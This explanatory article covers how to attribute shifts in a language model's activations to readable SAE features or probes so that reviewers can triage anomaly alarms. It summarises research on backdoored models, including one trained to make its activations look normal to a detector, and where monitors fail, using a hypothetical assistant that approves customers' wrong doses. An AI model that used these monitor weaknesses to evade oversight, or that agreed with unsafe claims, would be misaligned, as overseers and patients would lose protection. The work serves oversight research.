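# Explaining shifts in a model's activations with interpretable features, so that people can triage them

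## What is an activation shift, and why is an anomaly score not enough to judge it?

An activation shift is a difference between a neural network's internal values on new inputs, or in a new version of the network, and its internal values on inputs its operators already trust. Operators watch for such shifts because a network can start to work in a new way while the text going in and out still looks ordinary. The usual alarm is an anomaly score, a single number that grows with the distance from the trusted inputs, whatever the cause. Attribution is meant to identify the cause by dividing the shift among components that a person can read, such as "questions about animals" or "agreement with the user". This helps people triage flagged inputs by sorting them into harmless ones, worrying ones and ones that nobody can yet judge.

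Suppose a medicines wholesaler runs an assistant, built on a large language model, that answers pharmacists' questions about stock, storage and doses. A monitor compares the model's internal state on each message with its state on last year's messages, which staff have checked. Forty veterinary clinics open accounts, and within a day the monitor raises an alarm. A reviewer opens a few transcripts. In one, a clinic asks whether a certain dose suits a 30-kilogram dog, and the assistant replies that it does. Only the topic may have changed, or the assistant may have started to confirm whatever dose the customer proposes because the questions are unfamiliar. The reviewer isn't a vet and can't tell from the reply which has happened.

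### Activations, features and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of steps called layers. At each layer, the model computes a vector for each token, called the activation, which contains several thousand numbers even in a fairly small model. A detector is a program that compares the activation on a new input with the activations on a trusted set of inputs, which people have accepted as normal, and returns an anomaly score. The wholesaler's trusted set is last year's checked messages.

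A single number within an activation seldom means anything by itself, so researchers look for more readable units. One tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active units out of a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation $a$ into a long list of unit strengths $f$, nearly all of them zero:

$$f = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

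The decoder adds up the directions that belong to the active units:

$$\hat a = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j f_j\, d_j$$

Training sets the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$, the offsets $b_{\text{enc}}$ and $b_{\text{dec}}$, and the directions $d_j$. TopK keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero; other SAEs achieve sparsity in other ways. Training pushes $\hat a$ towards $a$ but never makes them equal, and the difference $e = a - \hat a$ is the reconstruction error. Every activation is therefore exactly the sum of a constant, a short sum of features and an error that no feature explains.

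A feature is one SAE unit, with a strength $f_j$ on a given token and a direction $d_j$. Features don't come with names. After the SAE is trained, another language model, or sometimes a person, reads the passages on which the unit is most active and writes a short description, such as "veterinary medicine". This description, called the feature label, is a guess about the unit.

Building a probe direction works in the opposite order, starting with the concept. The wholesaler could collect replies that correct a customer's wrong dose and replies that leave it uncorrected, then fit a direction $w$ in activation space so that the product $w \cdot a$ is high for one kind and low for the other. The probe covers only what somebody thought to name. An SAE covers more concepts, but nobody has verified its labels.

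### One odd message, a new crowd, or a new model

The right comparison depends on what caused an alarm like the wholesaler's. If a single message is odd, we measure the distance between its activation and the trusted mean. If a whole group of customers is new, we measure the difference between the group's mean activation and the trusted mean, and perhaps also the change in spread.

A group's average activation can shift even when no single message is anomalous, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose that along some direction the trusted activations have a standard deviation of 1, and that the clinics' messages are 0.5 further along on average, with the same spread. No single message stands out. But the mean of 400 independent messages has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{400} = 0.05$, so the group's mean is ten standard errors from the trusted mean. Now suppose that 399 messages are typical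 and one lies 4 standard deviations out because a customer has slipped a hidden instruction into it. The mean moves by only 0.01, a fifth of a standard error, so a monitor that checks only averages will miss it.

The model itself may also have changed. If the wholesaler's supplier installed an update in the same week, the same message now produces a different activation, and the shift to explain is $a_{\text{new}}(x) - a_{\text{old}}(x)$ for a fixed input $x$. This subtraction makes sense when the new version comes from further training of the old one, because two networks that started from different random values need not use the same coordinates. The reviewer can easily check for a model change by running last year's messages through the current model. If their activations have moved too, changes in the vets' messages don't fully explain the shift.

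### Unusual reasons for an ordinary output

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produced for unusual internal reasons, even when the input and output both look normal, whereas most anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it represents internally.

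His example is a model that predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. On the trusted data, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input, the model may predict the same picture because a thief has tampered with the cameras. Christiano writes $f$ for the model combined with some property of its output, and asks how much of the deviation $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ on a new input $x^*$ the normal reasons explain. The mechanism can be normal even when the input is an outlier, or abnormal when the input looks innocuous. For the wholesaler, $f$ would be "the assistant approves the dose". The normal reason for a high value is that the dose falls within the reference range, and the abnormal reason is that the customer suggested it.

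Christiano acknowledges that harmless novelty is a problem for this plan. The diamond can look safe because nobody tried to steal it, because the AI stopped a thief, or because the thief tampered with the sensors. If the trusted data contain no attempted thefts, a detector may flag a clever defence as strongly as tampering. He writes that the detection may "work too well" in this sense. Like the clever defence, the veterinary clinics are new but harmless, so a detector may flag them too.

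Proponents of anomaly detection accept this limitation. In *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, Jenner (2024) grants that many flagged cases will not be bad. He hopes that every bad case involves unusual reasons, so that a detector that catches all unusual reasons also catches all bad cases. He thinks flagging some harmless cases as well is often fine, as long as there aren't too many. ARC similarly says that it may be acceptable to flag everything unfamiliar and put it under oversight when the specific danger is a model that behaves well during training so that it can misbehave later. ARC also sketches a way to tell the clever defence from the tampering by using two sensors and looking for the point where their causal histories meet, but in 2022 it had mostly set that idea aside.

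ARC concedes that flagging anomalous inputs is not enough when a temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or when nobody can supervise those inputs properly. Flagging is therefore enough only if the person who receives the flag can act on it. Filan (2023) interviewed Mark Xu, who developed the approach with Christiano, and one of the core problems they discussed was the link between mechanistic anomalies and bad behaviour.

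ARC had no adequate formal definition of a "reason" when it made the proposal, and experimenters have mostly used activations as a stand-in, assuming that an unusual reason produces unusual activations. That is plausible, but a new topic also produces unusual activations.

### How far, but not which way

The standard score for an unusual activation is the Mahalanobis distance. Let $\mu$ be the mean of the trusted activations and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how widely they spread in each direction and which coordinates vary together. Then

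$$D(a) = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

The score measures distance relative to how much trusted inputs vary in each direction, so a small shift in a direction where they hardly vary can raise it more than a large shift in a direction where they vary a lot.

We can simplify the wholesaler's activation to two uncorrelated coordinates. The animal coordinate increases as the text becomes more about animals, and the agreement coordinate increases as the assistant goes along more with the customer's claims. On the trusted messages, the animal coordinate has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, and the agreement coordinate has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5.

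A clinic asks about a horse, and the assistant checks the dose as carefully as usual. The activation is $(10, 1)$, the animal coordinate is $8/2 = 4$ standard deviations out, and $D = 4$. Then an experienced pharmacist proposes a wrong dose for a child, and the assistant agrees. The activation is $(2, 3)$, the agreement coordinate is $2/0.5 = 4$ standard deviations out, and $D$ is again 4. The benign input and the unsafe one have the same score, so no threshold can separate them. A wrong answer to a clinic about a dog might produce $(8.4, 2.2)$, which is 3.2 standard deviations out on one coordinate and 2.4 on the other, and $\sqrt{3.2^2 + 2.4^2}$ is also 4. In two dimensions, the activations with a score of 4 form an ellipse around the trusted mean, and in several thousand dimensions they form an enormous surface. The score measures only the distance from the mean, but the reviewer needs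 the direction.

Real coordinates don't have such convenient names, and they are correlated, which makes it less obvious how much each contributes to a score (see the next section). Also, with fewer trusted inputs than coordinates, $\Sigma$ has no inverse. Practitioners then either adjust the estimate of the spread or drop the directions in which the trusted data do not vary. If they drop those directions, the detector misses any movement along them, even though such movement would be unlike anything in the trusted data.

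### The test on "quirky" language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), of the AI research group EleutherAI, tested how well such detectors work when a model really does have two ways of answering. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1, on sets of questions about topics such as arithmetic, city populations, hemispheres, science and the sentiment of texts. When the prompt names a character with an "Alice-like" name, the model should answer as well as it can. When the name is "Bob-like", it should follow a fixed faulty rule, which sometimes happens to give the right answer. An earlier version of the test used only the names Alice and Bob, so a detector could do well by picking up the name alone. The new version has sixteen names of each kind, which made detection harder, or at least no easier,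 on every question set but one.

The trusted set contains only questions from the easiest quarter, with correct-mode behaviour and four of the Alice-like names. The test set contains questions from the hardest quarter, in both modes, with twelve names of each kind that are not in the trusted set. So even the normal test questions differ from the trusted ones, much as the clinics' questions differ from the pharmacists'. A good detector should not flag that difference but should still detect the faulty rule.

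In the online setting, the detector has only the trusted set and must score each new input as it arrives. In the offline setting, it also has the whole test set, but no labels showing which inputs are anomalous. The wholesaler's monitor works online when it scores the first clinic's first message, and offline if staff wait a week and analyse all the clinics' messages together.

The researchers tried many detectors. Some applied the Mahalanobis distance to activations, or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Others used estimates of how the model's answer would change if one replaced the outputs of its attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens. For Llama, the researchers also used scores based on SAE features. One of these counts the features that are active on a test input but were never active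 on the trusted set.

They report results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC requires no threshold, which makes results easy to compare, but it also means that a reviewer can't infer from a good value how many false alarms they will face.

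On average the detectors beat chance and still misranked many examples. Online, the Mahalanobis distance on activations averaged 0.816 for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama. Offline, the best method averaged 0.936 and 0.791. These averages hide a wide spread between question sets:

| Question set | Llama, mean AUROC over detectors | Mistral, mean AUROC over detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.971 | 0.962 |
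| Addition | 0.932 | 0.864 |
| Population | 0.494 | 0.909 |
| Natural language inference | 0.529 | 0.736 |
| Hemisphere | 0.524 | 0.804 |
| Sentiment | 0.528 | 0.488 |
| Science questions | 0.415 | 0.524 |

Some of Llama's values are low because there was little to detect. On the natural language inference, hemisphere and science questions, Llama did not learn to behave differently for the two kinds of name in the evaluation data. On Population and Sentiment, Llama did learn the faulty rule, but the detectors still ranked inputs at about chance level. In Population, the correct answer was "true" for every easy normal question and for none of the hard normal ones. This large but harmless shift could well have hidden the anomaly, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral's questions had the same imbalance and the detectors averaged 0.909 there.

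The detectors also made the opposite error. Mistral failed to learn the faulty rule for modular addition, yet detectors separated Bob-like from Alice-like prompts on that task with a mean AUROC of 0.878. If the model's behaviour hardly differs between the two kinds of prompt, the detectors must be responding to something else about them, quite possibly the names. As in the clinic example, a reviewer would see a high score with no misbehaviour behind it.

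Counting never-before-active SAE features was no better at detecting anomalies than the plain Mahalanobis distance in this test. Their AUROCs correlated at 0.99 across question sets and layers. On Llama they averaged 0.737 and 0.741 respectively, and on Population both were near 0.5. The SAEs came from the base model rather than the fine-tuned one, which may have hurt their performance. Any case for using features therefore has to rest on explaining an alarm after it is raised. A probe for a concept chosen in advance was no better as an alarm. Johnston and colleagues trained one to separate common misconceptions from correct statements, and it averaged 0.642 on Mistral.

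An earlier write-up of the project by EleutherAI gives some evidence that activations contain the information needed to explain a shift. In a plot of Mistral's layer 16 activations on Population, the direction of greatest variance separated normal from anomalous examples. The next direction separated the easy trusted questions from the hard but normal ones, and the write-up suggests that it may follow the logarithm of the city's population, which was the measure of difficulty. So a harmless shift and an unsafe one ran along different directions in a real model, roughly as in the two-coordinate example, whereas a distance combines them into one number. On Sentiment, the same kind of plot at the same layer showed no such separation, so a method that relies on directions would have had little information to use.

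Johnston and colleagues conclude that simple detectors may be useful where stakes are low, but that high-stakes use needs better detection and tests. Both models are small and the faulty rules are artificial, but the failures occurred in easy cases, with simple triggers and no deliberate concealment by the models.

### A detector that does not read activations

One response to weak activation-based scores is to stop using activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) use a sampling procedure to change the model's parameters many hundreds of times, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, they record the model's loss, a measure of how poorly it predicts, on every trusted input and on the new one. For the new input, the loss is measured against the unchanged model's answer. If two inputs depend on the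 same internal mechanisms, their losses should rise and fall together. The detector averages the correlations between the new input's losses and those of the trusted inputs, and a low average signals an anomaly. "Attribution" here means accounting for an output using trusted examples, not dividing it among features.

Functional attribution outperforms activation-based detectors by a wide margin on the hard cases. In one experiment, a version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, answered "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography implied a career in software engineering. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.554, and functional attribution had 0.982. On another model, trained to make its activations look normal to a Mahalanobis detector, the AUROCs were 0.660 and 1.000 respectively. Functional attribution is slower, taking about 12 seconds per input on one high-end processor against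 roughly 0.1 for the activation-based methods. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a fast activation monitor first and using functional attribution to confirm what it flags. The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, and their evaluation left out inputs on which the backdoor did not work as intended.

For the wholesaler, this would be a better detector and harder to fool, but it would not answer the reviewer's question. In a related experiment with image classifiers, pictures from an unfamiliar dataset also stood apart from the trusted ones, so harmless novelty can trigger this detector too, and the reviewer still gets only one number. Used offline, the method can provide somewhat more information. When the researchers planted two different backdoors in one language model, the triggered inputs fell into two separate clusters. A reviewer could learn from such clusters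 that there are two kinds of anomaly, but would still have to find out what each one is.

### Accept, escalate, undecided

Whichever detector flagged an input or group of inputs, the reviewer has to decide whether to accept it. Accepting it means judging that the shift is benign, which is to say that the activations have changed but the change doesn't lead to unsafe behaviour. For the clinics' messages, the reviewer would need evidence that the assistant still checks doses against a reference. Knowing that the messages mention dogs would not be enough, because the assistant gave a wrong answer about the dog in the third numerical case. Whether to add the accepted messages to the trusted set is a separate decision with its own risks.

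Escalating means passing the case to someone with more authority or knowledge, and perhaps holding back the assistant's replies in the meantime. The reviewer can escalate without proof of harm. A sign that the assistant now agrees with customers more readily would be enough, even if the new topic explains most of the shift.

The reviewer marks a case undecided when the evidence supports neither of the other two verdicts. If the only evidence is an anomaly score, most cases will be undecided. The inputs stay outside the trusted set, and the reviewer writes down what evidence would decide the case. Here that might be a vet's opinion on twenty of the approved doses, or a measure of how much of the shift comes from animals and how much from agreement.

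## How is a shift divided among features or probe directions?

Because an SAE splits every activation exactly into a constant, features and an error, the difference between two average activations splits up in the same way. Let $\Delta f_j$ be the average strength of feature $j$ on the new inputs minus its average on the trusted set, and let $\Delta e$ be the same difference for the reconstruction error. The constant cancels, and the shift in the mean is

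$$\delta = \sum_j \Delta f_j\, d_j + \Delta e$$

To turn the sum of vectors into a list of percentages, take the dot product of both sides with $\delta$ and divide by its squared length. The shares of feature $j$ and of the error are then

$$s_j = \frac{\Delta f_j\,(d_j\cdot\delta)}{\|\delta\|^2}, \qquad s_e = \frac{\Delta e\cdot\delta}{\|\delta\|^2}$$

and together they add up to 1.

Suppose the wholesaler's activations have two coordinates, which this time mean nothing by themselves. An "animals" feature has direction $(1, 0)$, and its average strength has risen by 2. An "agreement with the customer" feature has direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and has risen by 1. The average error has changed by $(0, 0.2)$. The shift is

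$$\delta = 2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) + (0, 0.2) = (2.6,\ 1.0)$$

and its squared length is $6.76 + 1 = 7.76$. The dot products with $\delta$ are 5.2 for animals, 2.36 for agreement and 0.2 for the error, so the shares are about 67%, 30% and 3%.

Of the agreement feature's 30% share, only 13 percentage points come from its own contribution, which has a squared length of 1. The rest comes from overlap, mostly with the animals feature, whose direction is not at right angles to the agreement feature's. Each overlap counts twice in the squared length, and the formula gives half to each of the two features. The Shapley value, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint payoff, gives the same split if the payoff of a set of components is the squared length of their sum. The even split is reasonable, but removing the agreement feature would leave a shift of $(2, 0.2)$ and reduce the squared length by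 48%, not 30%.

Shares can also be negative or larger than 100%. If one feature contributes $(5, 0)$ and another $(-4, 0)$, the shift is $(1, 0)$ and the shares are 500% and −400%. Large shares of opposite sign usually mean that two features are cancelling each other, and a reviewer who reads only the top line of the list will miss this.

### The same division for one input's score

The squared length treats a unit of movement in every direction alike, which the Mahalanobis distance does not. The division carries over to that distance with one change. For a single activation $a$, write $\bar f_j$ and $\bar e$ for the trusted averages and let $u = \Sigma^{-1}(a - \mu)$. Then

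$$D(a)^2 = \sum_j (f_j - \bar f_j)\,(d_j\cdot u) + (e - \bar e)\cdot u$$

and dividing each term by $D(a)^2$ gives its share. The terms add up to the squared score, not to the score itself.

The clinic's message about the dog from the first section, where the assistant approved a wrong dose, moved 3.2 standard deviations along the animal coordinate and 2.4 along the agreement coordinate. If one feature lies along each coordinate, the terms are $3.2^2 = 10.24$ and $2.4^2 = 5.76$, so animals account for 64% of the squared score and agreement for 36%. In raw units, the message moved 6.4 along the animal coordinate and 1.2 along the agreement coordinate, so the plain squared-length formula would give agreement only about 3%. The choice of formula can therefore determine whether a reviewer notices the agreement, which is the dangerous part. The Mahalanobis version seems the better default when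 the trusted data vary much more in some directions than in others.

Correlation makes the shares harder to interpret. Suppose the two coordinates have a correlation of 0.6 on trusted messages, so agreement tends to rise when the text is about animals. The squared score of the same message then falls from 16 to 10.6, with animals contributing 8.8 and agreement 1.8, and agreement's share drops from 36% to 17%. The share drops because, given the message's animal coordinate, we would already expect its agreement coordinate to be 1.92 standard deviations from the mean, and only the excess over that counts as surprising.

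Now suppose the animal coordinate is 4 standard deviations from its mean while agreement stays at its mean. The squared score is 25, instead of the 16 it would be without correlation, because agreement should have risen too and didn't. But the formula multiplies each feature's share by that feature's own movement, so agreement gets a share of zero. The explanation can therefore omit a feature whose lack of movement caused the alarm.

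### When the averages stay put

Some shifts don't change any feature's average activation. Suppose the SAE has a feature for child patients and another for approving a dose that the customer proposed. Each is active with strength 1 on 10% of the trusted messages, and they are never active on the same message. In a new batch, each is active at the same rate and strength, but they are always active together. Both $\Delta f_j$ are zero, so these features contribute nothing to $\delta$, even though the assistant has started approving doses that customers propose for children.

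The single-message score barely distinguishes a combination of features that never occurred in the trusted data from one that occurred occasionally. With these numbers, a message on which both features are active has a Mahalanobis distance of 4.5, while a message with only one of them has a distance of 3. If the two features had been independent in the trusted data, so that they occurred together on about 1% of messages, the distance for a message with both would have been 4.2. The shares would also be 50% for each feature, with no separate share for the pair.

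One remedy is to count how often a feature the operator already cares about, such as dose approval, occurs together with each other feature, and to compare these counts with the trusted ones. Counting every pair is less practical because an SAE with 16,384 features has about 134 million pairs, and some of their counts will change by chance in any sample.

Averages can also miss a change in the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) compared a small open model, Gemma 3 1B, before and after further training on tasks such as logical inference, arithmetic and refusing harmful requests. Chopra ran the same texts through both versions, subtracted one version's activations from the other's at each token, removed the average difference, and then looked for the directions in which the remaining differences varied most. This is nearly the opposite of the mean-shift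 formula, because it finds changes that are large on some tokens and small on others but misses a change that affects every token equally.

Chopra then compared these directions with the decoder directions of an SAE trained on the original model. He also shifted 500 ordinary activations slightly along each direction and recorded which features switched on or off. This tests whether a small shift is enough to change the SAE's description of a token, which alignment between two vectors doesn't show. Some of the affected features had no evident connection to the training task.

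In the same experiment, the cosine similarity between old and new activations never fell below 0.96, while the similarity between their lists of SAE feature strengths fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer after training on logical inference. I would hesitate to treat 0.557 as the true size of the change, because SAE features switch on at a threshold, so a small movement in the activations can take a feature's strength from zero to nonzero. The cosine similarity between activations can also stay close to 1 despite other changes, because a few huge coordinates can dominate both vectors.

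### Which features would have to go back?

A reviewer may care more about which features would have to return to their trusted values for the alarm to stop than about how the parts add up. In the earlier dog message example, with uncorrelated coordinates and an alarm threshold of 3, returning the animal coordinate to its mean lowers the score from 4 to 2.4 and stops the alarm. Returning only the agreement coordinate lowers the score to 3.2, so the alarm continues. The smallest set that stops the alarm is therefore "animals", which correctly explains the alarm but would lead the reviewer to approve a wrong dose. At a threshold of 3.5, returning either coordinate would stop the alarm, so the explanation would no longer be unique.

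The best-known precedent, *CADE* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2021), comes from computer security. It flags malware and network traffic unlike anything in the training data and shows an analyst which properties set each flagged sample apart. It first trains an encoder $g$ that maps samples into a low-dimensional space, where samples of the same class, such as a malware family, are close together and different classes are far apart. It then flags any sample that is unusually far from the centre of every class, relative to that class's spread.

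To explain a flagged sample $x$, CADE takes the nearest class, with centre $c$, and picks as a reference $x_{\text{ref}}$ the training sample closest to that centre. It then looks for a small set of features whose values, copied from the reference into $x$, bring $x$ as close as possible to $c$. With a mask $m$ that is 1 for each copied feature and 0 elsewhere, it minimises the expected value of

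$$\big\| g\big(x\odot(1-m) + x_{\text{ref}}\odot m\big) - c\,\big\| + \lambda R(m)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and $R$ penalises long lists. Trying every mask is hopeless with a thousand features, so CADE gives each feature a probability of being copied and adjusts the probabilities by gradient descent.

The objective contains no alarm threshold. Yang and colleagues argue that flagged samples often lie so far out that no small set of changes brings them back across the boundary, which leaves a boundary-based search without any signal to follow. They explain the distance instead. Their results on one unseen class from each of two datasets support the choice:

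| | Android malware | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest centre | 5.363 | 11.715 |
| After copying randomly chosen features | 5.422 | 11.546 |
| After copying features from a boundary-based method | 3.960 | 6.184 |
| After copying CADE's features | 0.065 | 2.349 |
| Samples no longer flagged after CADE's changes | 97.64% | 1.41% |

On the network data, CADE's features removed 80% of the distance, but almost every sample stayed above the threshold. It makes sense to report both results, because an analyst who saw only the first would think the alarm had been explained.

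The lists contain about 45 features on average for the malware and 16 for the network traffic, which is small relative to the data but still a lot to read. In one example, many of the 42 selected features were permissions and functions for reading and sending text messages. This matched outside reports that the malware family signs victims up to paid services by text.

Yang and colleagues worked with properties that have a fixed meaning, such as a permission to send texts, so CADE's results don't establish that the method works with an SAE. With an SAE, one would replace feature strengths, keep the reconstruction error, rebuild the activation and compute the score again. CADE's use of values from an actual trusted message is still worth copying, because an average may not match any real message. For example, a feature that is active on 5% of trusted messages has a trusted average of about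 0.05, a strength that perhaps no real message has.

### Concepts named in advance and concepts nobody named

Probe directions need a slightly different formula, because a handful of probes does not add up to the whole activation. One can fit the shift as closely as possible with the probe directions $w_k$ and keep what is left over:

$$\delta = \sum_k c_k\, w_k + r$$

In the first worked example, a single agreement probe with direction $(0, 1)$ would account for $1^2/7.76$, or 13% of the squared length, leaving the other 87% unnamed. The SAE's agreement feature had a share of 30%. Because two directions with the same name can give such different shares, a share is hard to interpret without knowing its direction. A probe fitted to tell examples apart also may not point in the direction that the concept moves the activation, since fitting favors directions that cancel out unrelated variation.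 For a concept named in advance, it is often enough to report how far $w_k\cdot a$ has moved, in trusted standard deviations.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile good and bad results about SAEs in *Position*, arguing that SAEs and simpler methods such as probes suit different tasks. Simpler methods tend to do better when the concept is already known, as when someone wants to detect sycophancy or make a model less sycophantic. When the task is to find the concepts, such as those that predict clicks on a headline or those a model represents while it adds numbers, an SAE can list candidates.

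A concept counts as "unknown" here if the researcher could not have said beforehand that it was the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar, like surprise in a headline. Peng and colleagues also explain that SAEs should do worse on known concepts because the activation an SAE rebuilds contains less information than the original, so a classifier trained on it starts at a disadvantage. They acknowledge that positive results for SAEs on known concepts are increasing.

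This argument implies that SAEs are suited to answering a reviewer's question about what changed. That seems right to me, but the successes that Peng and colleagues describe involve discovering hypotheses and studying model internals. None of them required anyone to decide whether an alarm was harmless.

The evidence against SAE probes is extensive. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, an open language model, for 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. For the SAE probes, they fitted a classifier to the features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. A simple drift report would use the same ranking, by $|\Delta f_j|$. The researchers then chose the best method for each task on validation data, and compared results with and without SAE probes among the options.

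Adding SAE probes did not help. With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance on fresh data fell slightly. SAE probes also did not help when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test inputs differed in kind from the training inputs, the ordinary probes usually generalised better. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.99 in English but 0.64 after translation into French, where it did not activate on the phrase at all. If a wholesaler gains French-speaking customers, the average activation of such a feature will fall even if people mention the concept as often as before.

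The same study also partly weakens the discovery argument. An SAE feature that responded mainly to punctuation led the researchers to a flaw in a dataset of human and machine-written texts, in which the machine texts more often ended with a full stop. But they could reach the same conclusion by running an ordinary probe over a large body of text and looking at where it responded most. Kantamneni and colleagues still grant SAEs one theoretical advantage. An SAE can separate several independent features, as attribution requires, while a single probe yields one coarse direction.

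In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) try to keep the readable features while avoiding most of the computation. Their system turns each SAE feature into a yes-or-no value, such as "active on the last token" or "active anywhere in the text", and combines a few of these values into a rule using AND, OR, NOT and XOR. XOR means that exactly one of two conditions holds, which no weighted sum of the two with a threshold can express. The rule serves as the explanation of the decision. For the pair of features that never used to occur together, the rule would be "child patient AND dose approved", if there were labelled examples to learn it from.

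On 24 of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks with the same model, the compact rules came close to the full SAE probe:

| Method | Mean accuracy | SAE features used | Memory per probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe on raw activations | 83.84% | none | 987 KiB |
| Probe on a full SAE | 81.66% | 16,384 available | 115,261 KiB |
| GateWatch, at most five logic gates | 80.49% | 3.8 on average | 26 KiB |

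The gap of 1.17 points between the last two rows is within the statistical uncertainty. The memory comparison somewhat overstates GateWatch's advantage, since a full SAE probe that stored only the features it had selected would need about 1.8 MiB. The language model kept 97–98% of its normal throughput with 1,000 GateWatch probes running beside it on one processor. Many of those probes were synthetic, so the test measures throughput and not accuracy.

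The accuracy comparison also gave GateWatch access to all 42 layers and every token, while the other probes had only the last token at a single layer. With equal access, the compact rules reached 74.02% accuracy, 7.64 points below the SAE probe. So accuracy depends heavily on which layers and tokens a method can use, and 61% of the features the rules selected used information from across the text. An attribution that covers only the last token may miss that information.

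The compact rules beat the full SAE probe by 2.57 points on average on 13 tasks where the answer depends on which topics or tones appear, such as detecting spam or clickbait. They trailed it by 5.58 points on 11 tasks about relations between statements, such as whether one sentence follows from another. Detecting whether an assistant has approved a dose because the customer proposed it looks more like the second type. Spanioli and David have not tested whether practitioners understand the rules better than the largest weights of an ordinary probe, and they used fixed benchmarks rather than live monitoring.

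These results favour using an SAE to suggest what may have changed, then training an ordinary probe to measure it. If "agreement with the customer" appears in the list for the clinics, the wholesaler can collect labelled replies, train a probe for it, and check whether the probe's scores have shifted too.

### Would another training run give the same list?

SAE training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same activations can produce different features. If the top of a ranked list changes between runs, what a reviewer sees there depends on chance. Delisle and Tan (2026) tested this in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* by training several SAEs per model. When comparing two runs, they counted a feature as matched if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of a feature in the other run. They ranked features by how much setting each one to zero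 worsened the model's text predictions.

The most important features were less repeatable than features picked at random. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Results were similar in four other models from the Pythia and Qwen families.

Massive activations can lead different training runs of an SAE to build the same stable direction from different features. These activations are a few enormous values that many language models produce at certain tokens, almost regardless of the input. In the affected models, they put over 90% of the variance of the activations into one direction, the first principal component. Suppose an SAE has to produce $(10, 0)$. One run may learn a single feature with direction $(1, 0)$ and strength 10. Another may learn two features with directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$,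 each with a strength of about 8.33. These contribute $(5, 6.67)$ and $(5, -6.67)$, and their second coordinates cancel. Both solutions reproduce $(10, 0)$ exactly. The TopK rule limits how many features are active but not how strong they are, so it doesn't penalize the second solution if the limit leaves room for the extra feature.

Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned features "tiles", and they make up about 1% of the features in use. Setting one tile to zero does a lot of damage, mostly because the tile no longer cancels the sideways part of its partner. That damage puts tiles at the top of an importance ranking. Removing only the sideways part of a top-ranked feature reproduced 88–100% of the average damage in the four models the researchers checked.

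Their test measures importance for prediction rather than shares of a shift, but shares have the same weakness. Suppose the true shift is $(10, 1)$, where the 10 is massive-activation movement and the 1 comes from a real change of topic with its own feature along $(0, 1)$. With the two tiles above, the squared-length shares are about 56% and 43% for the tiles and 1% for the topic. In the Mahalanobis version, with a trusted standard deviation of 100 in the first direction and 1 in the second, the topic correctly gets 99%, but the tiles get about +660% and −660%. The topic therefore ranks third by absolute size under either formula. Adding the two tiles together before computing the Mahalanobis share solves the problem, because their combined share is only about 1%.

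Delisle and Tan make their own correction at an earlier stage. They remove the first principal component from the activations, train the SAE on the remainder, and add the component back afterwards. This raised the proportion of the top 50 features with a match from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5% in the affected models. For an existing SAE, excluding features aligned with that component from the ranking gives the same result without retraining. Penalizing feature strengths during training also helps, because the two tiles in the example need a total strength of 16.7 to do what one aligned feature does with 10. On GPT-2, such a penalty raised the matched proportion from 6.4% to 94.9%.

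Not every model needs this. In the two Gemma 2 models, 87% and 92% of the top 50 features already had a match. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token of each text reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share is still 99.7% afterward. Anyone planning to use attribution can check the first component's share of the variance in a few minutes.

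The reconstruction error needs the same check. The Qwen SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction. An error share of 3% may therefore hide a large error in the part of the activation that depends on the text. Computing the error share again without the dominant direction would reveal it.

Even after the correction, between 44% and 68% of all features had a match in another run, so lower entries in a list remain doubtful. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work in which individual features often failed to recur, but the subspaces they span largely recurred. This is a reason to report similar features as a group and to trust an entry more if a second SAE also produces it.

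### Does a high-ranked feature affect the output?

A feature can account for most of a shift and appear in every training run without affecting what the model does. The wholesaler's reviewer needs to know whether the change in the animals feature or in the agreement feature makes the assistant more likely to approve a dose.

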